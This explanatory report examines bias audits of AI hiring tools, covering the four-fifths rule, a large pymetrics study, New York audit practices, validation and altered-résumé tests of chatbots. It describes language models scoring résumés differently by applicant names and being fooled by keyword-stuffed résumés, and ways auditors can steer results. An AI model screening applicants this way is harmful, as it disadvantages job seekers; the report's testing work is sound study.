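
| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (for A) |
| Job 2 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (for B) |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

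Each job fails the four-fifths rule when analyzed separately, but the pooled data pass because the groups' overall selection rates are equal. A rejected member of group A who applied for job 1 doesn't benefit when the tool selects group A at a higher rate for job 2.

Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose the tool recommends 80% of warehouse applicants and 20% of bank applicants in both groups. If 150 of A's 200 applicants choose the warehouse but only 50 of B's 200 do, and the rest choose the bank, the pooled rates are 65% and 35%, and B's ratio is 0.54. An employer could reasonably object to the pooled figure.

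Some statistical methods compare the groups within each job and then combine the comparisons. These would remove the false disparity in the warehouse example, but the two opposite disparities in the table would still cancel out. Only separate results for each job would show both disparities.

### Four million applications to one vendor

Until 2026 it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, provides the best evidence so far. The researchers obtained pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which covered 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Applicants played the company's games, and its models gave each a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its published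 results.

The team first pooled applicants across all positions. The tool had recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and no racial group's ratio fell below 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier used the same method and reached the same conclusion. The team then tested each position separately, as the Uniform Guidelines envisage, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

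| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

In the paper, the 26% and 15% are shares of applications from Black and Asian applicants, although Stanford HAI's article about the study describes them as shares of applicants. Some people applied more than once, so the shares of applicants who had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on their group are higher, at 31% for Black applicants and 19% for Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most successful group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from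 Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

The share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants was 3% in sales, 14% in business and finance, and 17% in computing and mathematics. Even combining positions by occupation hid nearly all of the adverse impact. The combined ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

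Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the result to Dunham with a hypothetical model that favors a group for warehouse jobs and rejects it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. She said the team had found roughly that pattern. However, the tool recommended Black applicants less often overall, and the published figures suggest that the average was above the threshold more because many positions had no adverse impact than because opposite biases canceled out.

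### Objections to the study

When hundreds of positions are tested, some will appear to have adverse impact by chance. The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard method, which limited the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. Without the correction, 136 positions rather than 82 would have shown adverse impact on Black applicants. Chance is also a poor explanation for the difference between groups, because only six positions had adverse impact on Hispanic candidates, who submitted nearly as many applications as Black candidates did.

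A better objection is that the team applied an American rule to worldwide hiring. Only about a third of the applicants who gave a country were in the United States, and the paper does not report results for American positions separately. The disparities are real wherever they occurred, but an unknown number fall outside the EEOC's jurisdiction. Most applicants also did not report their race, which the researchers think led them to undercount the positions with adverse impact.

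The cut-off of 0.5 is another simplification. Some employers split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and employers who interviewed only the top tier may have had larger disparities than the study found.

The researchers also could not tell whether the scores predicted good work or whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model at similar cost, so they don't claim that any employer broke the law. They had no record of how recruiters would have judged the same people, so the data cannot show that the tools "increase racial bias," as Stanford HAI stated. Pymetrics assesses applicants with games, and the findings may not apply to vendors that score résumés.

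The vendor has not defended itself publicly. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Under its agreement with the researchers, the company could see negative findings 30 days before they submitted the paper, start fixing the problems, and have the paper describe what it had done, but the paper describes no fixes.

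The findings are even more striking because pymetrics told its auditors in 2020 that it released a model only after the model met the four-fifths rule on thousands of volunteers. The most likely explanation is that the volunteers did not resemble the applicants. Raghavan and Kim warn that a model can pass such a test on one set of data and fail it on another.

Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the company to be an example of best practice, and that buyers tend to take a clean audit at face value. Employers can also post an audit that the vendor commissioned. For example, Paramount posted BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) on its website, and the letter in that document is addressed to the vendor, pymetrics.

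*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* recommends that auditors test each position separately, but notes that New York's guidance may suggest the opposite. In one of the city's worked examples, a vendor provides data from several employers, and the auditor appears to combine the data before calculating a single set of ratios.

### Small groups and combined groups

Reporting results separately makes the groups smaller. New York City lets auditors leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023), the auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio themselves. Auditors most often omit Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives.

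A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage as the definition of "too small". In an audit of 50,000 applicants, the auditor may omit a group of 900, which is large enough for a reliable comparison. In an audit of 500, the auditor has to include a group of 11, even though one more rejection could change its ratio drastically.

Groups that combine race and sex are smaller still, but leaving them out can hide disparities. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 white women and 60 of 100 Black men, but only 40 of 100 white men and 40 of 100 Black women. Men and women advance at the same rate, as do Black and white applicants. But the ratio of Black women's selection rate to the highest group's rate is 0.67, which an audit would miss if it analyzed race and sex only separately.

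In the pymetrics data, an audit by sex alone would have found very little adverse impact, on women in 17 positions and on men in one. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. Both figures are well above the 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, because each group's selection rate is now compared with the highest rate among more groups.

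### Choosing the comparison group

Dividing by the highest selection rate can exaggerate differences between groups, because with many groups the highest rate is partly due to luck. If a tool advances half of its applicants at random, it has no bias, yet the lowest impact ratio among 14 combined groups of 100 people each would typically be about 0.7. With five groups of 20, it would be about 0.6.

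A small group can distort every other ratio in the audit if it has the highest selection rate. Suppose a group with 1.5% of the data has a rate of 70%, the highest rate among the larger groups is 60%, and Asian applicants have a rate of 50%. If the auditor compares Asian applicants with the small group, their ratio is 0.71. If the auditor leaves the small group out, their ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes.

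Auditors disagree about how to calculate the impact ratio. The city defines it as a group's rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the 116 audits they collected. Most of these audits were by DCI Consulting Group, on HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI combined its data in a way that sometimes compared groups with one that didn't have the highest rate. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have chosen the comparison group from those that made up more than 2% of the data, but also published the ratio of a smaller group with a higher rate.

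Either method can be honest, and ignoring a tiny group when choosing the comparison group is statistically sensible. But a reader can't compare a ratio of 0.83 in one audit with the same ratio in another if the auditors chose their comparison groups differently.

### The ratios that employers published

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In the earlier Cornell study, nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but that study counted individual ratios rather than audits and used a different collection of audits. An audit can contain more than 20 ratios, and a single low one puts it among the 53%. When Gerchick and colleagues treated the results for sex, for race and for combined groups as separate sets, 23% of the sets had a ratio below 0.8.

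None of the low ratios came from comparisons of men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which group had the lower rate or which group it was compared with. Chance in small groups would produce similar results, so the low ratios don't show that half of these tools discriminate. The remaining tools could still discriminate, because many of the audits used the median as the cut-off or pooled data from several employers, and both can hide a disparity.

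### What the four-fifths rule is good for

Raghavan and Kim trace much of the confusion about the four-fifths rule to its origins. Federal agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to look at first, and stated that the rule was not meant for resolving individual complaints. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court declined to treat it as generally decisive. Yet software developers have widely adopted it as if it were the legal definition of fairness.

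The rule is also harder for selective employers to satisfy. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, and the second passes with a ratio of 0.81. Yet the gap in hiring rates is only 0.5 percentage points in the first process and 17 in the second, where Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected.

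Their deeper objection is that a tool picking people at random passes every test that compares selection rates, including the significance tests.

Even so, Raghavan and Kim would keep these tests for lawsuits, with good reason. A court can always count who advanced, even though it can't observe how rejected applicants would have performed. A model that reproduces biased performance reviews will look accurate, but the gap in selection rates will still be visible. Vendors who expect such a test also have a reason to look for an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity.

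According to the National Law Review, the EEOC has noted that rescinding its version of the Uniform Guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them. New York's formulas don't depend on the four-fifths rule.

### Picking the favorable answer

Each of these choices gives an employer, vendor or auditor some room to steer the audit toward a favorable result. Gerchick and colleagues mention the term "discrimination-hacking" for this, by analogy with researchers who run many analyses and publish the one that gives the result they want.

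A tool that should fail can easily pass if the auditor can choose which data to test. Suppose a tool advances 40% of one group and 30% of another, so the true ratio is 0.75, and the auditor tests it on 200 applicants from each group. Random variation will lift the measured ratio to the passing threshold of 0.8 or higher about a third of the time. If the auditor can choose among five such samples, from different months or regions, at least one will pass about 85% of the time. The city allows employers to limit the data to a period or region as long as they explain why, which is easy to do.

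Raghavan and Kim describe other ways a vendor can make its results look fairer. It can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, which raises the group's selection rate in the test but changes nothing for real applicants. If the audit tests for statistical significance, the vendor can use a smaller sample, in which fewer differences are significant. When software searches a platform for the ten best candidates, nobody has applied, so the vendor can define the pool as everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications, and report whichever version gives the best ratio.

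Vendors can also choose among models, since they commonly rebuild and retest a model until it passes. This may be a sincere effort to make the tool fairer, and it often succeeds. But a vendor that tries 30 models on the same test data may end up with one that happens to suit the people in that data, and the disparity can return when others apply. The auditor can guard against this by testing the final model on data the vendor has never used.

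Raghavan and Kim doubt that a central set of test data for regulators would work, because a video tool needs recorded interviews and a questionnaire tool needs answers to its own questions, so a regulator would have to collect new data for each product. A simpler safeguard is for the auditor to write down the period, jobs, cut-offs and comparison group before seeing any results, and to publish everything calculated on that basis. Local Law 144 doesn't require this, and a reader who sees one favorable ratio usually can't tell how many others the auditor calculated first.

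## Testing validity and testing with altered résumés

Even honestly calculated impact ratios don't show whether a tool picks people who can do the job, or whether it would have scored an applicant differently under another name. To find out, an auditor has to compare scores with how people perform at work, and change applications to see whether their scores change.

### Running a validation study

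In a validation study, the employer analyses what the job involves and picks a measure of doing it well, such as sales, error rates or supervisors' ratings. It then needs assessment scores and performance figures for the same people. The quick way is to have current employees take the assessment and compare their scores with their records. The slower way is to score applicants, hide the scores from the managers who will rate them, and wait a year or so for performance figures on those who are hired. The slower design is more convincing, because current employees have nothing at stake and may not try as hard as applicants do, and managers can't be swayed by scores they haven't seen. Neither design measures how rejected applicants would have performed.

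The main result is usually the correlation between scores and performance. Even a correlation of 0.3, which accounts for only 9% of the variation in performance, can help an employer with thousands of applicants. But a small study can't measure the correlation precisely. If a study of 60 employees finds a correlation of 0.30, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.51. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the employer decides how many people a meaningful study needs.

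A study may also support one use of a score but not another. Under the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), evidence that is good enough for a cut-off may be too weak to justify ranking people, if ranking has a greater adverse impact. Suppose a study shows that people who score below 40 usually fail in the job. That supports a cut-off at 40, but it doesn't show that an applicant with 91 is better than one with 85, and many hiring tools rank people on differences that small.

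Auditors can first check whether a tool gives the same person the same score twice, because a score that changes with details unrelated to the job can't be a good measure of the applicant. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an audit by Rhea and colleagues of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict personality. Both products' results changed substantially with such details, including the résumé's file format.

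### When the guidelines call for a study

The guidelines require a validity study only where there is adverse impact, so clients usually don't have to validate a tool if its vendor keeps the impact ratios above 0.8. The guidelines only encourage these clients to use valid procedures. Raghavan and colleagues observe that validation then becomes a business decision. A client that wants good staff may still insist on a study, but nobody else will require the vendor to produce one.

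Under the EEOC guidelines, if the whole hiring process for a job has no adverse impact, federal agencies will not usually expect the employer to examine or validate its separate parts, even a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose a video tool advances women at 0.7 times the rate of men, and the interviewers then favor women enough to even out the hires. The agencies would normally take no action over the tool, although a woman it rejected could still try to sue.

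The Office of Legal Counsel criticizes the same rules from the opposite direction. It argues that the guidelines push employers to think about race all the time, because nearly every practice has some adverse impact on somebody and an employer often can't know whether it is exempt until it has compared groups. That is a fair objection to requiring validation only when selection rates differ between groups. Requiring evidence of validity whatever the selection rates, which is close to what Webster proposes, would avoid that objection. It would not address the office's other complaint, that validation studies cost too much.

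For now, the guidelines still matter in court. Christopher Patrick, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis, says in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that judges continue to cite them as the standard approach. OPM has removed them from the federal government's own hiring rules but still requires selection methods to be job-related and based on a sound job analysis.

### Equal selection rates, unequal accuracy

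Differential validity is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 300 people in each group would do it very well. The tool advances the 300 highest-scoring men and the 300 highest-scoring women, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But its scores correlate with performance at 0.4 for men and only 0.1 for women. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the results look like this:

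| | Men | Women | Choosing by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with performance | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Applicants advanced | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Strong performers among those advanced | 142 | 102 | 90 |
| Strong performers rejected | 158 | 198 | 210 |
| Chance of advancing for a strong performer | 47% | 34% | 30% |
| Chance of advancing for anyone else | 23% | 28% | 30% |

Men who are good at the job are twice as likely to advance as men who are not. Women who are good at the job advance 34% of the time, compared with 28% for other women, so the tool chooses among women almost at random. The calculations New York requires would not reveal this problem.

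If the employer hired everyone the tool advanced, the men would perform 0.46 standard deviations above the average applicant and the women 0.12, even though male and female applicants were equally able. A manager who saw the employer's performance records might wrongly conclude that women are weaker at the job. A vendor that retrained the model on the same records could build that mistake into the next version.

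An auditor would need scores and performance records for about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as a score-performance correlation of 0.4 in one group and 0.1 in the other. That is several times as many employees as pymetrics typically had for building a model, so most single employers couldn't run this test. A vendor with many clients could, if those clients hired for similar jobs and measured performance in the same way.

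The same records would also reveal predictive bias, psychologists' term for scores that systematically understate or overstate how well a group will perform. If women who score 60 do the job as well as men who score 70, a cut-off of 65 rejects women who are as good as men it accepts. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the American Psychological Association, in its principles for employee selection, tells practitioners to look for predictive bias and explicitly rejects the view that fairness requires equal outcomes. A psychologist and a New York auditor could therefore correctly apply their own standards to the same tool and reach opposite conclusions.

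### Testing whether a tool can read a résumé

An auditor who has no performance records can still give the tool résumés that should be easy to tell apart. Webster did this in 2025 with the free versions of eight public chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Some had both a fast version and a slower "thinking" version, so Webster tested 13 versions in all.

Webster wrote three résumés for invented people: a finance manager applying to be a finance director, a human resources (HR) manager applying for a similar job at a larger company, and a call-center manager applying to be a senior vice president for fraud. Three recruiters with an average of 18 years' experience confirmed that the first was the best fit for its job and the third was the worst. Each chatbot then scored every résumé for all three jobs, with no names on the résumés.

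The results for the HR job show how far apart the chatbots were:

| Résumé submitted for the HR job | GPT-4o (ChatGPT) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-center manager | 61 | 92 |
| Finance manager | 24 | 89 |

Across all the jobs, whether the résumé matched the job explained 79% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores and none of the variation in Grok's.

Webster also had the chatbots score two résumés for the finance director job, both for a person who had only worked in the service industry. One was well written and honest. The other included finance terms that made no sense in context, such as a mention of overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the honest résumé 15 and the one with finance terms 92. The slower version of Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, gave them 10 and 89.5. GPT-4o and the fast version of Gemini gave both résumés low scores,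 and GPT-4o described the one with finance terms as satirical or incoherent.

Grok would have done very well in a bias audit. Its average scores for the finance and HR résumés did not change when Webster added names that suggested different races and sexes. Webster calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality", in which a tool treats groups alike because it hardly distinguishes between candidates. That explanation fits the HR results, but Grok scored the honest service résumé at 15, so it doesn't give every résumé the same score. More likely, it rewards business vocabulary, which all three main résumés contained.

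Passing these tests proves little, as Webster acknowledges. A tool that can tell a finance manager from a waiter may be useless at finding the best of 50 finance managers. The study is also small, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Still, an employer could run the same checks on its own résumé scorer in a day, and a tool that fails them should not be used to reject applicants.

### Correlations that nobody can explain

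Psychologists traditionally designed tests around traits that research had already linked to good work. Machine learning software instead searches a recording or a game for anything that correlates with high performance, and may select features that no expert would have chosen. Raghavan and colleagues ask whether a vendor should rely on the cadence of a candidate's voice, or use reaction time to predict how long someone will stay, if nobody can explain why these measures work.

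There is a reasonable case for using measures, such as reaction time, even when an employer can't explain why they predict job performance. Criterion validity requires only that scores predict or correlate with important parts of the job, and the EEOC guidelines do not require an employer to explain why they do. Interviewers also follow hunches they can't explain, and they rarely check whether the hunches work. If reaction time kept predicting performance among new groups of employees, an employer would have better evidence for it than for most interview questions.

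Some of these correlations are due to chance. Suppose a vendor measures 1,000 features unrelated to performance in a group of 60 employees. About 50 will correlate with performance at roughly 0.25 or more, either positively or negatively. The vendor can eliminate most of these by testing the model on employees it did not use to build it. Even a real correlation may not last, and nobody knows what would make it disappear. For example, if fast reactions correlate with success only because the company recently hired a group of young gamers for its best territory, the correlation will disappear when the territories change.

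A feature may also predict performance by picking up something the employer is not allowed to use, and fresh data won't solve this problem. Reaction time slows with age and with some disabilities. A stammer or speaking a second language changes the rhythm of speech, and facial expressions may reflect a person's health. When a model uses thousands of such features, even a critical expert may not notice that the model is indirectly measuring disability. Under the psychologists' principles, practitioners should provide "a clear rationale" that links scores to the job, but pymetrics once advertised "millions of data points" for each candidate, far too many to justify one by one.

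Raghavan and colleagues suggest reconsidering the legal standards for validity, since a statistically valid test can rest on ethically problematic correlations. Predictive power alone seems too weak a reason to use a feature that relies on such a correlation. A vendor that can't explain a feature should at least show that it predicts well for new employees, that it predicts about equally well for each group, and that the model becomes noticeably less accurate without it. If accuracy hardly drops, the vendor has little reason to keep the feature.

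### From field experiments to software

Altered-résumé tests began as experiments on employers, in which researchers answered real job adverts and counted the replies. In the best-known example, "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively white names received substantially more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with distinctively Black names.

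Later experiments varied more than names. In one that Webster describes, the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis found that Black graduates of Harvard, Stanford and Duke got only about as many callbacks as white graduates of much less selective universities. Gaddis had invented the applicants, so he could rule out other differences between them that might explain such a gap in ordinary hiring.

To test software, the researcher submits the applications to the tool instead of to an employer. This is much faster, and the researcher sees a score for every application instead of waiting for a phone call. The researcher can also submit the same résumé many times, which an employer would notice.

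### Building and comparing the pairs

The tester starts with a résumé that fits the job and makes copies that differ in one signal. Webster used 18 names that suggested Black, Hispanic or white men or women, each with a matching email address, and a control version with the words "Name Redacted". Every chatbot received the same instructions, to act as a recruiter with more than 20 years' experience and give a score from 1 to 100. Each résumé went into a new chat, in random order and more than once, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. (Webster later discovered that many of the invented Gmail addresses belonged to real accounts, and recommends using internet domains reserved for examples.)

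Writing enough résumés by hand is slow. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) use language models to write them, which would let a company repeat the test whenever it updates its tool. But the model might change more than it should, for instance by giving the older candidate a duller career. To guard against this, the researchers first generate a neutral résumé, then tell the model to insert one signal and leave the qualifications alone. They also recommend using one company's model to write the résumés and another's to score them, in case a model gives higher scores to writing in its own style. They include candidates who don't fit the job, because a signal might help a weak candidate as well as hurt a strong one.

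The tester then compares each résumé with its own copy. Suppose a tool screens 500 résumés, each under a white-associated name and again under a Black-associated one:

| | Black-associated name advanced | Black-associated name rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **White-associated name advanced** | 180 | 28 |
| **White-associated name rejected** | 12 | 280 |

The selection rates are 41.6% and 38.4%, for an impact ratio of 0.92. A significance test that treated the two sets as separate groups of 500 applicants would not find a significant difference. But 460 of the résumés got the same result with both names, so only the other 40 are evidence of whether the name had an effect. Of those, 28 were selected only with the white-associated name and 12 only with the other name. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen less than 2% of the time.

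Some of those 40 changes may still be noise, because language models can give different answers to the same question. The tester can estimate how many by submitting identical copies of the same résumé. Noise alone should move about as many résumés up as down, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance between 28 and 12, not the total of 40.

### What the tests of language models found

Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported in 2024 that language models favored résumés with white-associated names over those with Black-associated names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. An and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. According to Webster's summary, several leading models gave women higher scores than men but gave Black men lower scores.

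Webster's own results are more varied still. The table shows how many points a name added to or took from the average score of the same résumé without a name, for a few of the 39 combinations of chatbot and résumé:

| Chatbot and résumé | Black women | Black men | Hispanic women | Hispanic men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fraud | −20.8 | −18.8 | −23.8 | −17.1 | −8.3 | −21.4 |
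| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HR | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.8 | −3.3 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HR | +2.0 | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.8 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | +5.0 | +3.2 | +6.2 | +3.6 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Grok 3, HR | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the same HR résumé, the fast version of Gemini marked white men down most and the slower version marked down only Black men, though the second result did not pass Webster's stricter test for chance findings. The fast version was also one of the two chatbots that keyword stuffing did not fool at all, so a tool can evidently read résumés well and still score them very differently depending on the name.

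Most of these figures compare a named résumé with an anonymous one, but real applicants all have names. If a chatbot takes 20 points off every named résumé, nobody's place in the ranking changes. The gaps between named groups matter more to applicants, such as the 15 points between white and Hispanic women on the fraud résumé, but Webster's main tests did not compare the groups directly.

Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, found much less. They tested the kind of model that many matching systems use, rather than a chatbot. It turns the résumé and the job description into lists of numbers and ranks candidates by how similar the lists are. The test covered five jobs and 100 candidates, each with a neutral résumé and nine altered versions that signaled such things as sex, age, disability or place of residence. For all nine, the changes in score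 and in who made the shortlist stayed within the limits the researchers had set. Some results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for how well the ranking put qualified people at the top. One of these concerned the neutral résumés, so a demographic signal can't have caused it. A staffing company has an interest in a favorable result, and the researchers present the test mainly as an illustration of their method.

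### Why the directions differ

These studies measured different things. Wilson and Caliskan's 85% is how often models preferred white-associated names, so a model that always preferred them by a tiny margin would score 100%. The other studies measured changes in scores or ranks. The studies also used different models, and Webster found that even two models from one company can give conflicting results.

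Bias also seems to vary by job. In an exploratory analysis, Webster found that differences between men and women were larger for jobs the chatbots estimated to be more female, while racial differences were smaller for jobs they estimated to be whiter. Because the estimates came from the chatbots, this links their scores to their own stereotypes rather than to the real workforce. A test on three office jobs therefore reveals little about how the same model would score nurses or welders.

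Developers' attempts to remove bias during training may explain some of the rest. An and colleagues suggest that these attempts overcorrected for sex but left a penalty for Black men in place. That would fit their results, and perhaps the low marks that some of Webster's chatbots gave white men, but neither study examined the training.

Some of the differences are probably noise. In a third of Webster's 39 combinations, the scores shifted significantly between one round of submissions and the next, in one case by 9.1 points. An employer has to test its own tool on its own jobs, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model, because it can't look up the right answer in the literature.

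### What altered résumés can and can't show

Testing a tool with résumés that differ only in the applicant's apparent race can show whether the tool responds to race. Selection rates can't separate the effect of race from that of other differences between the groups. Altered résumés therefore provide more direct evidence of disparate treatment than impact ratios do, and disparate treatment is the EEOC's current priority.

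Testing with altered résumés avoids several problems that New York's auditors face. The tester knows which group each application signals, so no demographic data are missing. The tester can also write as many résumés as the test needs, even for small groups. Age and disability, which Local Law 144 leaves out, are as easy to add as sex. A vendor can run the test before any real person applies.

Names are imperfect signals of sex and ethnicity, though. Webster asked each chatbot to guess the sex and ethnicity behind every name, and all of them guessed as intended. But a name also suggests class, region and when a family immigrated. Gaddis found that people see a name as less strongly Black or white if highly educated mothers in that group often choose it. A low score for one name may therefore be partly a reaction to class. The tests also tend to use distinctive names, which many applicants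 don't have.

Webster warns against treating results from a chatbot with a researcher's prompt as if they came from a commercial hiring system. A vendor may strip out names, split the résumé into fields or score it against a fixed list of requirements before any language model evaluates it. Testing with altered résumés hardly applies to tools that use games, because the input contains no information about the applicant's race to alter.

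A vendor can pass a name test by hiding the name, but other parts of the résumé still carry the same information. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had been trained on ten years of the company's résumés and had learned to mark down those containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Changing only the name from Emily to Greg would not have revealed either penalty. A tester would have had to suspect that the chess club and the college mattered, and change those too.

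Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, altered the records of real people from a US census, using an income above $50,000 to stand in for getting through to the next round. Barach's software changed each person's sex, race and age group to the favored one, scored the person again and flagged anyone whose result changed. Reviewers who checked only the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would have found 55% of the people harmed. The method did well partly because Barach counted people as harmed if the same alteration would have reversed their rejection.

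After Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the gap between groups narrowed considerably, but the impact ratio was still below four-fifths. The model also used education, working hours and type of employer, which Barach had treated as merit and left alone, and these differed between the groups too.

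## Reducing a disparity once it is found

An auditor can report a low impact ratio, but only the vendor can change the tool. Vendors can narrow a gap between groups in several ways. Some make the tool worse at ranking applicants, one has been illegal since 1991, and lawyers disagree about whether the others are legal.

### Test, remove, test again

Several vendors in the 2019 survey by Raghavan and colleagues described the same cycle of building a model, testing it for adverse impact, changing it and testing again. HireVue and pymetrics said they removed features that correlated strongly with a protected characteristic, or gave them less weight, and that this could reduce adverse impact significantly with little effect on accuracy. Knockri and PredictiveHire claimed to fix adverse impact but gave no further detail.

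Consider an invented game that measures problem-solving, reaction speed and persistence. Among men and among women, these correlate with sales performance at 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and they don't correlate with each other. Men and women sell equally well. In the game, however, men react faster by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and they do slightly better at problem-solving, by 0.1. The vendor weights each feature by how well it predicts sales, and the tool advances the top 30% of a pool with equal numbers of men and women. If all the scores follow bell curves, the procedure runs like this:

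| Version of the model | Men advanced | Women advanced | Impact ratio | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38% | 22% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Half the weight on reaction speed | 35% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No reaction speed | 32% | 28% | 0.90 | 0.27 |

The original model fails the four-fifths rule. The vendor finds that reaction speed is the feature most closely linked to sex and halves its weight. The ratio of selection rates is still too low, so the vendor removes the feature, and the model passes. If the employer hired everyone the tool advanced, the new staff would perform 0.31 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with 0.35 under the original model.

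The loss is small because reaction speed was a fairly weak predictor. It would be larger if the feature that separated men from women were also the best predictor of sales. A real model may have thousands of features, and when the vendor removes one and retrains, others that carry the same information can take its place, so the vendor has to test again after every change.

### An earlier attempt with exam questions

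Test publishers tried something similar in the 1980s. The Golden Rule Insurance Company had sued the state of Illinois and the Educational Testing Service on behalf of five Black candidates who failed the licensing exam for insurance agents. Under the settlement, the exam's writers had to prefer questions that at least about 40% of all candidates answered correctly and for which the correct-answer rates of Black and white candidates were within about 15 percentage points of each other.

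The settlement's method of favoring questions with small gaps between Black and white candidates didn't work well. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, a chapter of a 1989 report on employment testing, describes three years of results in which the gap between the two groups narrowed only modestly. One reason is that the questions with the smallest gaps tend to be the very easy ones, which nearly everyone gets right, and the very hard ones, which the settlement excluded. An exam with more easy questions is also worse at distinguishing good candidates from very good ones. The National Academies committee rejected the method.

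Vendors have more ways to reduce a disparity than the exam's writers did, because they can choose among far more features and retrain a model cheaply. But a feature may show no gap between groups simply because it barely distinguishes between applicants. A vendor that keeps only such features will end up with a tool that looks fair but predicts very little.

### Ranking each group separately

The most direct way to equalize selection rates is to rank applicants only against members of their own group. The US Employment Service did this with the General Aptitude Test Battery, which it had developed in the 1940s. By 1991, about 30 state employment agencies were giving the test to some 600,000 job applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

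Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average, so the service used within-group scoring, which critics called race-norming. It converted each raw score to a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or everyone else) and sent people to employers in order of percentile. For one family of jobs, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both ranked at the 70th percentile.

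Within-group scoring has a statistical advantage because it preserves the ranking within each group. In the game example, the employer would advance the top 30% of men and the top 30% of women, and the correlation with performance would stay at 0.31. Since men and women sell equally well, the people advanced would perform slightly better than those the original model picked. Raghavan and colleagues note that within-group scoring may in theory be the best way to equalize selection rates, because removing features can discard information that helps rank people within a group.

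The National Academies committee reached a similar view of the aptitude test, even though Black workers in its data had lower average performance ratings as well as lower scores. It assumed that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average and that the employment service referred the top 20% of majority applicants. The service would then refer only 4% of minority applicants if it used raw scores, but 20% if it used within-group scores. Switching to within-group scores would reduce the correlation between scores and job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20. On less favorable assumptions about how well the test predicted Black workers' performance, the correlation would fall from 0.23 to 0.18.

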